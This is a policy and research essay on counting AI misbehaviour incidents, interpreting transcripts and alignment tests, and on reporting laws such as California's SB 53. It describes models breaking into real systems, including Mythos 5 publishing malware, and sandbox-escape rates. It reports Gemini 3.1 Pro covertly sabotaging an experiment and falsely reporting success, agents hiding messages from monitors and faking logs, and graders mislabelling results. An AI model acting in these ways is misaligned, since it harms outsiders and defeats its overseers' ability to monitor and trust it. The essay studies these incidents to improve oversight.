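At least one break-in happened in each of the first two quarters, but a first-quarter report published in April would have listed none. The error would still not have been apparent in July, because Anthropic then dated the earliest incidents to April. Counting break-ins by date of disclosure would have given figures of zero, zero and four for the first three quarters, which would have looked like a sudden deterioration over the summer.

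When an incident is discovered also depends on when someone decides to look. Anthropic started its July review because OpenAI, a competitor, had disclosed an incident. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. If OpenAI had waited until October to disclose its incident, a third-quarter report from Anthropic might have contained none of them.

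Developers could reduce this problem by publishing updated totals for earlier quarters along with each new one. Readers could then see how quickly old totals grow and estimate how much the newest one will grow. Insurers use the same approach to estimate claims for accidents that customers haven't reported yet. In the invented example below, each row counts the incidents that happened in one quarter.

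| Quarter of the incidents | In the first report | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Second | 6 | 12 | – |
| Third | 5 | – | – |

Without restatement, readers would see 4, 6 and 5 incidents for the three quarters. But the first two totals both doubled within three months, and the first then grew by another 25%. If the other two follow the same pattern, the second quarter will end up with 15 incidents and the third with 12 or 13.

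This estimate depends on the developer always searching equally hard. A single search of 481 million transcripts would disrupt the pattern of late additions, because it could add years of old incidents at once. The developer should state which search found each late addition. Restated counts will still omit incidents that nobody finds.

Incident classifications also need updating. In July, Anthropic considered the three break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after studying the models' reasoning more closely, it attributed them partly to misalignment. A table of misalignment incidents would therefore have grown by three even though no new incidents had occurred.

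Changes in testing can also make a trend misleading. Anthropic has since extended a cutoff of internet access to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. If it reports fewer unwanted form submissions next quarter, the most likely reason is that its models had fewer chances to make them.

### Transcripts that no search can reach

Anthropic could find a break-in from January because it still had the transcript. Anthropic states in a footnote to its July post that it generally stores the records of benchmark evaluations. It keeps customers' transcripts for less time. If Haiku 4.5 had sent the false tip while working for a customer, and no monitor had flagged it, the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues described would have removed the transcript around 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic discovered the tip.

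Short retention can make a developer look faster at finding incidents than it is. If the developer deletes unflagged transcripts after 30 days, a search of them can only find incidents from the past 30 days, so every delay it records will be 30 days or less. A published average delay would then look reassuring because it leaves out incidents that would have taken longer to find. To interpret the average, readers would need to know how long the developer keeps each kind of transcript.

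Keeping all transcripts for years would make searches more complete, but customers' transcripts can contain medical questions, legal documents or trade secrets, and a larger store would expose more of them if it were stolen. A developer can limit the intrusion by having an AI model read the transcripts first and showing people only the cases it picks out. Having the model report only totals would limit the intrusion further, but then no person could check whether the cases were real.

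An AI provider can also ask customers for permission before anyone reads a suspicious transcript. This creates a selection effect, because a company whose agent has just leaked its own clients' data has good reasons to refuse.

Evaluations cause fewer of these difficulties. The infrastructure for the hacking exercises had no access to customer data, so staff could search the transcripts freely. This may be one reason Anthropic's 2026 disclosures concern tests and internal use. The disclosures are weak evidence that such behaviour is rarer in customer use, because customer transcripts are harder to search.

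Organisations other than the developer may hold some of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and planned to study the transcripts later. When outside testers run a model on their own systems, the developer may depend on those testers to keep and share the records.

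A complete transcript can also leave out much of what happened. It records the commands an agent gave and the responses it received, but a program the agent started may keep running after the transcript ends. Claude's malicious package, for example, ran on 15 computers that belonged to other people. Records of network traffic could reveal connections missing from the transcript. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such records for the evaluation environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. If nobody collected them at the time, searching every stored transcript can't replace them.

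## What recorded actions show about alignment

A complete transcript shows what a model did in one situation. Alignment also depends on what the model would do in others, so a reader has to infer its dispositions, or how it tends to act under given conditions. Glass, for example, is disposed to break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. A model's dispositions are harder to establish, partly because they are probabilistic, so the same model can act differently in the same situation.

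*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a fictional founder is closing his company and wants the AI agent on his laptop to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself from the investors. In 13 of 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records that could have served as evidence against him. In other runs of the scenario, it refused to send the investors a misleading notice, or sent the notice and later warned them about it against the founder's orders. Someone who had the log of only one run could conclude that GPT-5.5 helps with cover-ups or that it exposes them, depending on the run.

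Repeating the scenario solves only part of the problem, because the model may behave differently in situations nobody has tested. Before the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the same kind of intervention modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, mainly cooperation with misuse. But suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour.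 Claude Mythos 5 got into a real company's database while writing that the internet around it was simulated.

Even when the situation is clear, the motive may not be. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft's assistant could have obeyed the hidden commands knowingly or by mistake. The reasoning trace can help distinguish these possibilities, but only if it reflects the actual cause of the action. Anthropic's two readings of the same transcripts show how important that condition is.

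### One log, two readings

In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as mainly operational failures because it thought Claude had attacked real targets believing they were simulated. On 31 August it also named two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September it defined these more fully as *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. The transcripts were the same throughout, but by September Anthropic had run experiments on them.

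In the most serious transcript, Mythos 5 had to steal a secret from a fictional company. It read that one of the company's simulated employees regularly installed a software package, whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It decided to publish malicious code under that name. Getting an account took hundreds of actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After 15 outside systems had installed the package, the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, the model generally called all of this a simulation, and in July Anthropic took that at face value.

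To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the transcript on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may arise because nobody had asked the original model whether each output looked real. The comparison is fairer for the unreleased research model behind another of the break-ins, because that model debated at length whether the internet it was using was real. It took 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while separate copies judged 66% that way.

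The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published, it acknowledged this in almost none. It admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. These answers are hard to interpret because they changed with the wording of the question.

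Replay experiments test why a model acted without relying on its account of itself. Researchers cut off a transcript near a harmful action, edit the evidence the model sees, let it continue, and count how often it still takes the action. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should make the attack less frequent.

| Transcript | Change before the replay | Replays in which the model acted against the real target |
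|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the planned route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it reading |
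| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. It stopped only when told outright that the target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. The July reading is therefore partly right, because the model did stop when the evidence left no room for doubt. But it also went ahead while writing that the target might be real, which is reckless by Anthropic's definition.

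Opus 4.7 carried out a very similar attack, on a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, but for a different reason. It had identified the company as real and assumed that it had permission. Its behaviour changed in response to signs that it lacked permission, but hardly at all in response to signs that the company was real. Teaching models to recognise real systems would therefore not have helped prevent this break-in, though a reader who saw only the actions could put it in the same category as the other one.

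Good behaviour in a log can be partly luck. The research model's transcript ends with the model recognising a real company's name and stopping, but when Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model an explicit way to end the task without a penalty, and the model took it in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target had gone.

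Replays have their own bias, because they can start from a transcript in which the model is already misbehaving, and Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it was doing. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the misbehaviour in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AI graders scored most of the outputs, and the researchers couldn't check all of them.

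Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read concepts from a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool picked up a signal that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations.

Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own account of them. The same caution applies to any incident report that explains an action by quoting the model's reasoning.

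### Rates from adversarial tests

A replay explains only one transcript, so Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations to see how other models behave in similar conditions. In these simulations, an AI auditor simulates the environment and tries to draw out misbehaviour. One scenario is a misconfigured hacking exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Another consists of programming tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

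| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs of the hacking exercise, apparently for each model. If so, Mythos 5 would have done something severely harmful in 123 runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 50 and Opus 5 in about 47. The difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

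The models also rank differently in the two columns, which a single alignment score would hide. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape most often (although Anthropic names Mythos 5 in its caption), but its result in the hacking exercise was unremarkable. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of its hacking runs. A single score would also hide the variation in the replays, where Opus 5 always declined to proceed when the researchers put it in Mythos 5's position, but almost never declined when they put it in the research model's.

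Anthropic has reservations about the absolute rates, because the auditor pushes for misbehaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their output had already described the environment as simulated. That description was correct, so it is unclear how they would have acted in a real environment.

The 1.5% escape rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a similar design. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company had widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but the tests still have limits. Two months later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reported that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases designed to tempt them.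 Escape rates for Claude models range from 0% to 70%, and much of that variation may come from differences between the tests.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures by thinking up situations in which misbehaviour would do harm, having an AI auditor simulate them, and reading the transcripts. When they found a compelling case, they ran that scenario 20 times with each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model, and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one case, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the experiment had run successfully. It interfered openly in another eight runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run.

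With only 20 runs, 11 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and zero cases with a rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also warn against ranking the models because they refined this scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may be better suited to exposing those models' weaknesses. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

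### Why neither rate converts into the other

It is tempting to multiply a test rate by the number of real transcripts to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But the rate in ordinary use is a weighted average over many kinds of situation:

rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of use × probability of the behaviour in that situation)

An adversarial test estimates how likely a model is to misbehave in one situation, which the testers chose because they expected trouble. It doesn't measure how common that situation is. A model might escape its sandbox in 1.5% of cases when its task is impossible and the sandbox is weak, and never otherwise. It would then escape about once in 6,700 tasks if one real task in 100 met both conditions, but about once in 6.7 million if only one in 100,000 did.

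The calculation also can't be reversed to infer from the deployment record how often a model escapes when it can. One escape in 6.7 million tasks could come from this model, which usually stays inside when it could get out, or from a model that escapes at every opportunity but has had only one. The second model would become dangerous as soon as people gave it harder tasks.

A developer could narrow the gap by searching its logs for impossible tasks and weak sandboxes, then publishing how often these occurred and what the model did. Readers would then have an estimate of the missing share and could compare the model's behaviour in real and simulated cases.

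### Ordinary conduct and rare conduct

Routine records are better evidence about everyday conduct than adversarial tests are. They contain the tasks people actually set, in their real proportions, and most of these tasks give a model little reason to suspect a test. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find 20 false claims about finished work, the true rate is very likely between 0.12% and 0.31%. Next month's rate will probably be similar if the model and its uses stay the same. A random sample of manageable size also contains enough such claims for reviewers to measure what share of them a monitor catches. A company that wants an agent to process invoices learns more from the rate of false claims than from a test scenario about blackmail.

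For rare conduct with high stakes, a clean record is much weaker evidence. It counts against a suspected flaw only to the extent that the flaw would have shown up in the record. In terms of probability,

odds of the flaw afterwards = odds before × (probability of a clean record with the flaw ÷ probability of a clean record without it)

In these examples, a model without the suspected flaw always has a clean record. One reader has a 5% suspicion that a model is careless in a way that would have a 99% chance of showing up in half a year of monitored use. After a clean half-year, the suspicion falls to about 0.05%. Another reader has a 5% suspicion that the model pursues a hidden aim, which would have only a 20% chance of showing up in ordinary work over the same period. The same record lowers this suspicion only to about 4%. If the model would never act on its aim in ordinary work, the suspicion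 stays at 5% however many transcripts the developer checks.

Serious misconduct may grow out of milder habits that routine records would reveal. Anthropic's system cards offer some support for this, since they had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness before the company found the break-ins. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to look for users' credentials. But the frequency of the mild form was a poor predictor of the severe one. Late in training, a classifier flagged biased reasoning in 2.0% of Mythos 5's practice attempts, compared with 2.5–2.7% for Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the training tasks differed between models, but nobody could have used them to identify Mythos 5 as the model most likely to publish malware.

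A single bad action is more informative than a clean record. Mythos 5's transcript shows that the model will attack outsiders under some conditions, although it can't show how common those conditions are.

### Scores for following the model spec

Chan's proposal for regular reports on spec adherence would turn routine records into scores. He wants developers to break each behaviour in the spec into its parts. OpenAI's rule on honesty, for example, includes not lying and expressing uncertainty, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Developers could publish the results as updates to a system card or on a live dashboard, and explain how they measured adherence. Chan also wants them to collect significant violations, for instance by linking each rule to incidents where a model broke it.

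Chan questions how much a score of 95% means, and how much the difference between 95% and 98% means. A low score might reflect a behaviour that is hard to instil rather than a lack of effort. Two developers' scores may not be comparable even if their rules are nominally identical.

Compliance rates are hard to interpret partly because they depend on which conversations are counted. For example, if 2,000 of a million conversations involved a user in a mental health crisis and the model broke the relevant rule in all 2,000, its compliance rate would still be 99.8% if the count included the conversations where the rule didn't matter.

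Grading errors can have just as large an effect. Suppose a model follows a rule in 99% of cases, and the grader catches every violation but also marks 4% of the good answers as violations. The published score is then 95%. Reducing the grader's error rate on good answers to 1% would raise the score to 98%, although the model hasn't changed.

The grader will usually be another AI model, which may have a stake in the result. Lynch and colleagues gave AI graders transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. When they told the graders that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered "compliant" in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When they said that developers would use the "compliant" transcripts instead, it made this mistake in only 3.3%.

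With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the share of its answers without a usable label rose to 75.6%, mostly because it refused to choose. The researchers had selected transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, where Claude models may be especially inclined to defend a refusal. Graders would probably make fewer such errors on formatting rules. But a spec also contains rules about values, and for those a developer would need to publish how its grader performs on transcripts that people have already labelled.

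### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Readers have to work out for themselves what an adherence score means for safety. Anthropic addresses safety directly in its Risk Reports, where it describes how a model could cause serious harm, sets out the evidence and judges the size of the risk. It published these documents every few months in 2026: an assessment covering Claude Opus 4.6, an update for Mythos Preview in April and a further report in August. A new model doesn't always get its own report. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic refers to the August report and maintains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

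The April update shows how Anthropic combines different kinds of evidence. The table puts its main steps in simplified form.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Does it rest on logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models give an idea of what to expect | Patterns of use and experience with those models | Yes, largely |
| Training did not instil dangerous aims | Checks of the training tasks and of the model's attempts at them | Yes, on training logs |
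| The model would struggle to carry out a harmful plan unnoticed | Tests of whether it can keep secrets, reason without writing its reasoning down and act carefully | No |
| The model generally behaves well | Simulated scenarios and monitoring of use inside the company | Partly |
| Safeguards would catch or limit misbehaviour | Coverage of the monitors and tests of their recall | Partly |

The steps can make up for each other's weaknesses. A monitor that misses half of all cases may be good enough if the model is also bad at hiding information. But if several steps depend on the same assumption, such as that the model's written reasoning is honest, they can all fail together.

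If a new model differs little from its predecessors, their record in months of use is partial evidence about it. Anthropic devoted an appendix to Opus 4.6's continuity with past models. Mythos 5 shows that such similarity can't be assumed. Anthropic trained two versions of that model, only one of them on a set of tasks that teach a model to accept limits. It released the version without this training because its staff found that version much more usable and its alignment results seemed comparable, a choice the company now considers a mistake. In later tests for biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and the earlier Mythos Preview 2.4, so even a spotless record for Mythos Preview would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.

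The monitoring step also has a known weakness. One monitor described in the August Risk Report would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the serious break-in by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff in July. When researchers removed it, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The monitor would have caught the other two break-ins, but in the research model's case probably only because that model had commented on the harm in its reasoning.

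Anthropic still rated the risk "low" in the system card for Opus 5.5, which appeared about two weeks after it published this result. That may be justified, because the company had added monitors that block actions as they happen, and these reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. The rating also concerns catastrophic harm, and these break-ins were far from that. But readers could judge the rating better if Anthropic reworked the monitoring step of its argument, stated what recall it now assumes, and explained whether the conclusion would still hold if recall were 1%. METR's external evaluation of Opus 5.5 doesn't help here, because it examined the model's effect on AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment (METR, 2026).

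## Reports required by law

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to report to the state of California on risks similar to those in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reports to the state are confidential, while Anthropic's Risk Reports are public.

### Quarterly summaries in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a *frontier developer*. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

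Only large frontier developers must regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, meaning use inside the company, often before release. The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The law sets no maximum interval and doesn't require the office to approve the schedule.

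A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. CalMatters (2025) reports critics' complaint that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. The definition also leaves out most of the misbehaviour that monitors flag, such as deleted files and invented data.

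The reporting duty covers whatever assessments a developer has made, but sets no minimum standard for them. A large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes, among other things, how it assesses risks from internal use. A company that promises a thorough assessment every quarter must therefore carry it out, while a company with a vaguer framework can do much less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if companies only have to report the assessments they make, they have a reason to make fewer or less rigorous ones.

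The law also does not require figures from the developer's logs, so a summary can omit how many transcripts the monitors read, how many they flagged and what share of real cases they catch.

Three months is also longer than some models stay in internal use before they are announced. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it. If a developer files every 91 days and the timing is random, the chance that a filing date falls within a 42-day period is only 46%. Otherwise, the state receives its first summary covering the model after the announcement.

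Within the state government, Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers can't use the Act to get them.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This applies to confidential filings as well as public statements, but not to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The same maximum applies if a large developer fails to file a summary, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework.

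SB 53 also requires a "transparency report", which is a public document about a new model rather than a periodic report. It includes details such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. It doesn't have to include any figures about what the model did after release. A system card can serve as this report.

### Which incidents count

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a *critical safety incident* to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

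Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

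The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the law doesn't penalise a developer for searching late. Anthropic came across the transcript of its January break-in only in August, so a report at the end of August could have been on time even if the break-in had qualified as a critical safety incident.

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of these definitions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had been more cautious in July. The first three categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was limited. Under the fourth, they thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills rather than to provoke deception. They thought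 the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet.

The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing, when METR reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law allows a developer to amend its report if it learns more after filing, but has no equivalent step for an incident that the developer decided not to report.

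Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review it requires from 2027 covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The review can recommend applying the law to more companies, but it doesn't cover what counts as an incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had also removed a provision letting the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covers.

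No quarterly summary appears to be public, nor does any count of the summaries or incident reports the state has received. The official filing page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal and gives no numbers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

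From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The exemption from the Public Records Act covers individual filings but not this report, so the public should be able to obtain it. The report doesn't have to cover the quarterly summaries. For 2026, it could correctly list zero critical safety incidents even though about 700 AI agents attacked another company that year.

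### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, but only large ones file the regular summaries | Much as in California | Companies that have signed the Code |
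| Regular content | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Much as in California | How the company uses each model, its security measures and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| Rhythm | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | A report on each model, no quarterly summary |
| Incidents | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
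| Recipient | Cal OES | New York State | European AI Office |
| Publicity | Framework and reports on new models public, other filings confidential, annual information on incidents from 2027 | Framework public, with redactions | Full reports go to the regulator |

Delaney and colleagues describe the texts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical. Arnold and Llerena add that an Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. An event that falls outside the definition in California will therefore probably fall outside it in New York and Illinois too.

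The EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, but the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Signatories must also describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office could therefore learn things that California's summaries may omit, such as whether a model monitors its own successors.

The G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, which OpenAI answered in 2025, is voluntary.

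### Would any of them have covered the wiki?

OpenAI's agents didn't have to break in to use DseWiki as a message board, because anyone can edit the site. They caused no serious harm, which rules out the three categories under SB 53 that require harm.

The fourth category is harder to rule out. The agents exchanged tips on how to hide from human monitors, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's oversight. They were working on assessment tasks, but there is no sign that OpenAI had designed these to provoke deception. The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can coordinate out of sight are arguably better able to do serious damage later, but sharing tips on a dormant wiki is far from causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require a report, and Mission Local also concludes that the law didn't cover the incident.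 The RAISE Act probably wouldn't have required one either, and it wasn't in force.

OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but companies can report incidents as a precaution, so this doesn't show that the report was required. The Code's deadlines are for serious incidents, and if the worst consequence was the cleanup by the wiki's moderator, a report was probably optional. So none of the three regimes clearly required one.

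The wiki could still appear in a quarterly summary to California. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and agents that teach each other to avoid monitors are evidence of that risk. Whether OpenAI mentioned these agents depends on how it did its assessment, and only the company and Cal OES would know.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents. OpenAI means conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would cover Anthropic's break-ins but not the wiki, which had no such controls for the agents to bypass.

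Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report an event if it is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Unexpected behaviour and failures of a developer's safeguards would qualify, so the wiki would too. They also suggest that developers could stop reporting some types of event once people understand them well. Regulators who allow this should still collect a simple count of those events, so that nobody mistakes a drop in reports for a drop in the behaviour.

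### One report for all three regimes

In their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose a single report on internal use that would satisfy all three sets of rules. It would cover models that misbehave on their own initiative separately from employees who misuse models. For each, the developer would give evidence about means, motive and opportunity. A selection of the proposed indicators follows.

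| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting on its own | Test scores, the share of the company's own programming tasks the model can do, its ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored, cheating on tasks, signs of deception in its internal activity, observed misbehaviour | The model's permissions, monitoring, tests of the safeguards |
| Employee misusing a model | How much more the internal model helps with dangerous tasks than public models do | Staff vetting, records of security violations | Number of people with each level of access, logging |

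Some indicators measure how far AI has taken over a developer's research. The developer could compare what it spends on running models for research with its researchers' salaries, or compare the computing power used for AI-designed experiments with that used for experiments designed by people.

The threshold for listing observed misbehaviour is deliberately low, so OpenAI would have had to include the wiki. A developer would also have to explain why serious misalignment in a competitor's model isn't likely in its own. Under this rule, developers would routinely run checks like Anthropic's July search for break-ins.

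To address short periods of internal use, the developer would also send an updated report within 14 days if a new model or an unforeseen incident undermines its existing argument that internal use is safe. Under the proposal, the developer would still report quarterly in case many small changes add up to a large one.

Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about means to become less reassuring as models improve, and evidence about motive to become the most important. But motive is the hardest of the three to establish, as Anthropic's two readings of the Mythos 5 transcripts showed. The guide therefore asks developers to present the best counterarguments to their conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

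The proposal could become weaker over time because a developer would only have to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. If public models become more dangerous, a riskier internal model can pass the same test. Regulators could avoid this by also asking for an estimate of the total risk.

The guide is voluntary and goes beyond the legal minimum. Its list of observed misbehaviour would be subject to the same selection effects as any published count, so regulators would need to know its coverage, denominator and recall.

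### Confidential or public filing

Confidentiality is easiest to justify for security details. A description of how a company vets employees and logs their access would help a malicious employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put the material on insider threats in a confidential annex and publish a summary of the rest. The California Legislature similarly justifies its exemptions on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

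Companies may also be more candid in private, where admitting a monitor's failures is less likely to hurt their sales or share price. But Anthropic published how poorly its monitor would have done in the Mythos 5 break-in, and a confidential summary under SB 53 could legally omit such a finding.

Far more people can check a claim when reports are filed publicly. Volunteers found the wiki incident, and the Philadelphia police could confirm or correct parts of Anthropic's account of the false tip. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, publicly raised many of the important questions about the Hugging Face attack. They doubt that states will often have the expertise to deal with such matters alone.

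Under SB 53, even other officials might not see the quarterly summaries. The law expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not give them that power for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security.

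The state could publish much more and still keep most of the advantages of confidentiality. It could name the companies that file and publish their chosen schedules and the number of summaries received without helping attackers. This would also answer Bauer-Kahan's question of whether companies file at all. Figures such as a monitor's recall are more sensitive, but a developer could publish them after fixing the weakness they reveal.

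### Why disclosure rules need enforcement

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three "disclosure fallacies" in laws about the data companies use to train AI. First, lawmakers often require information that isn't detailed enough for their stated goal. Second, they assume companies will comply accurately without effective enforcement. Third, they expect disclosure to change companies' behaviour or the public's understanding when it may do neither.

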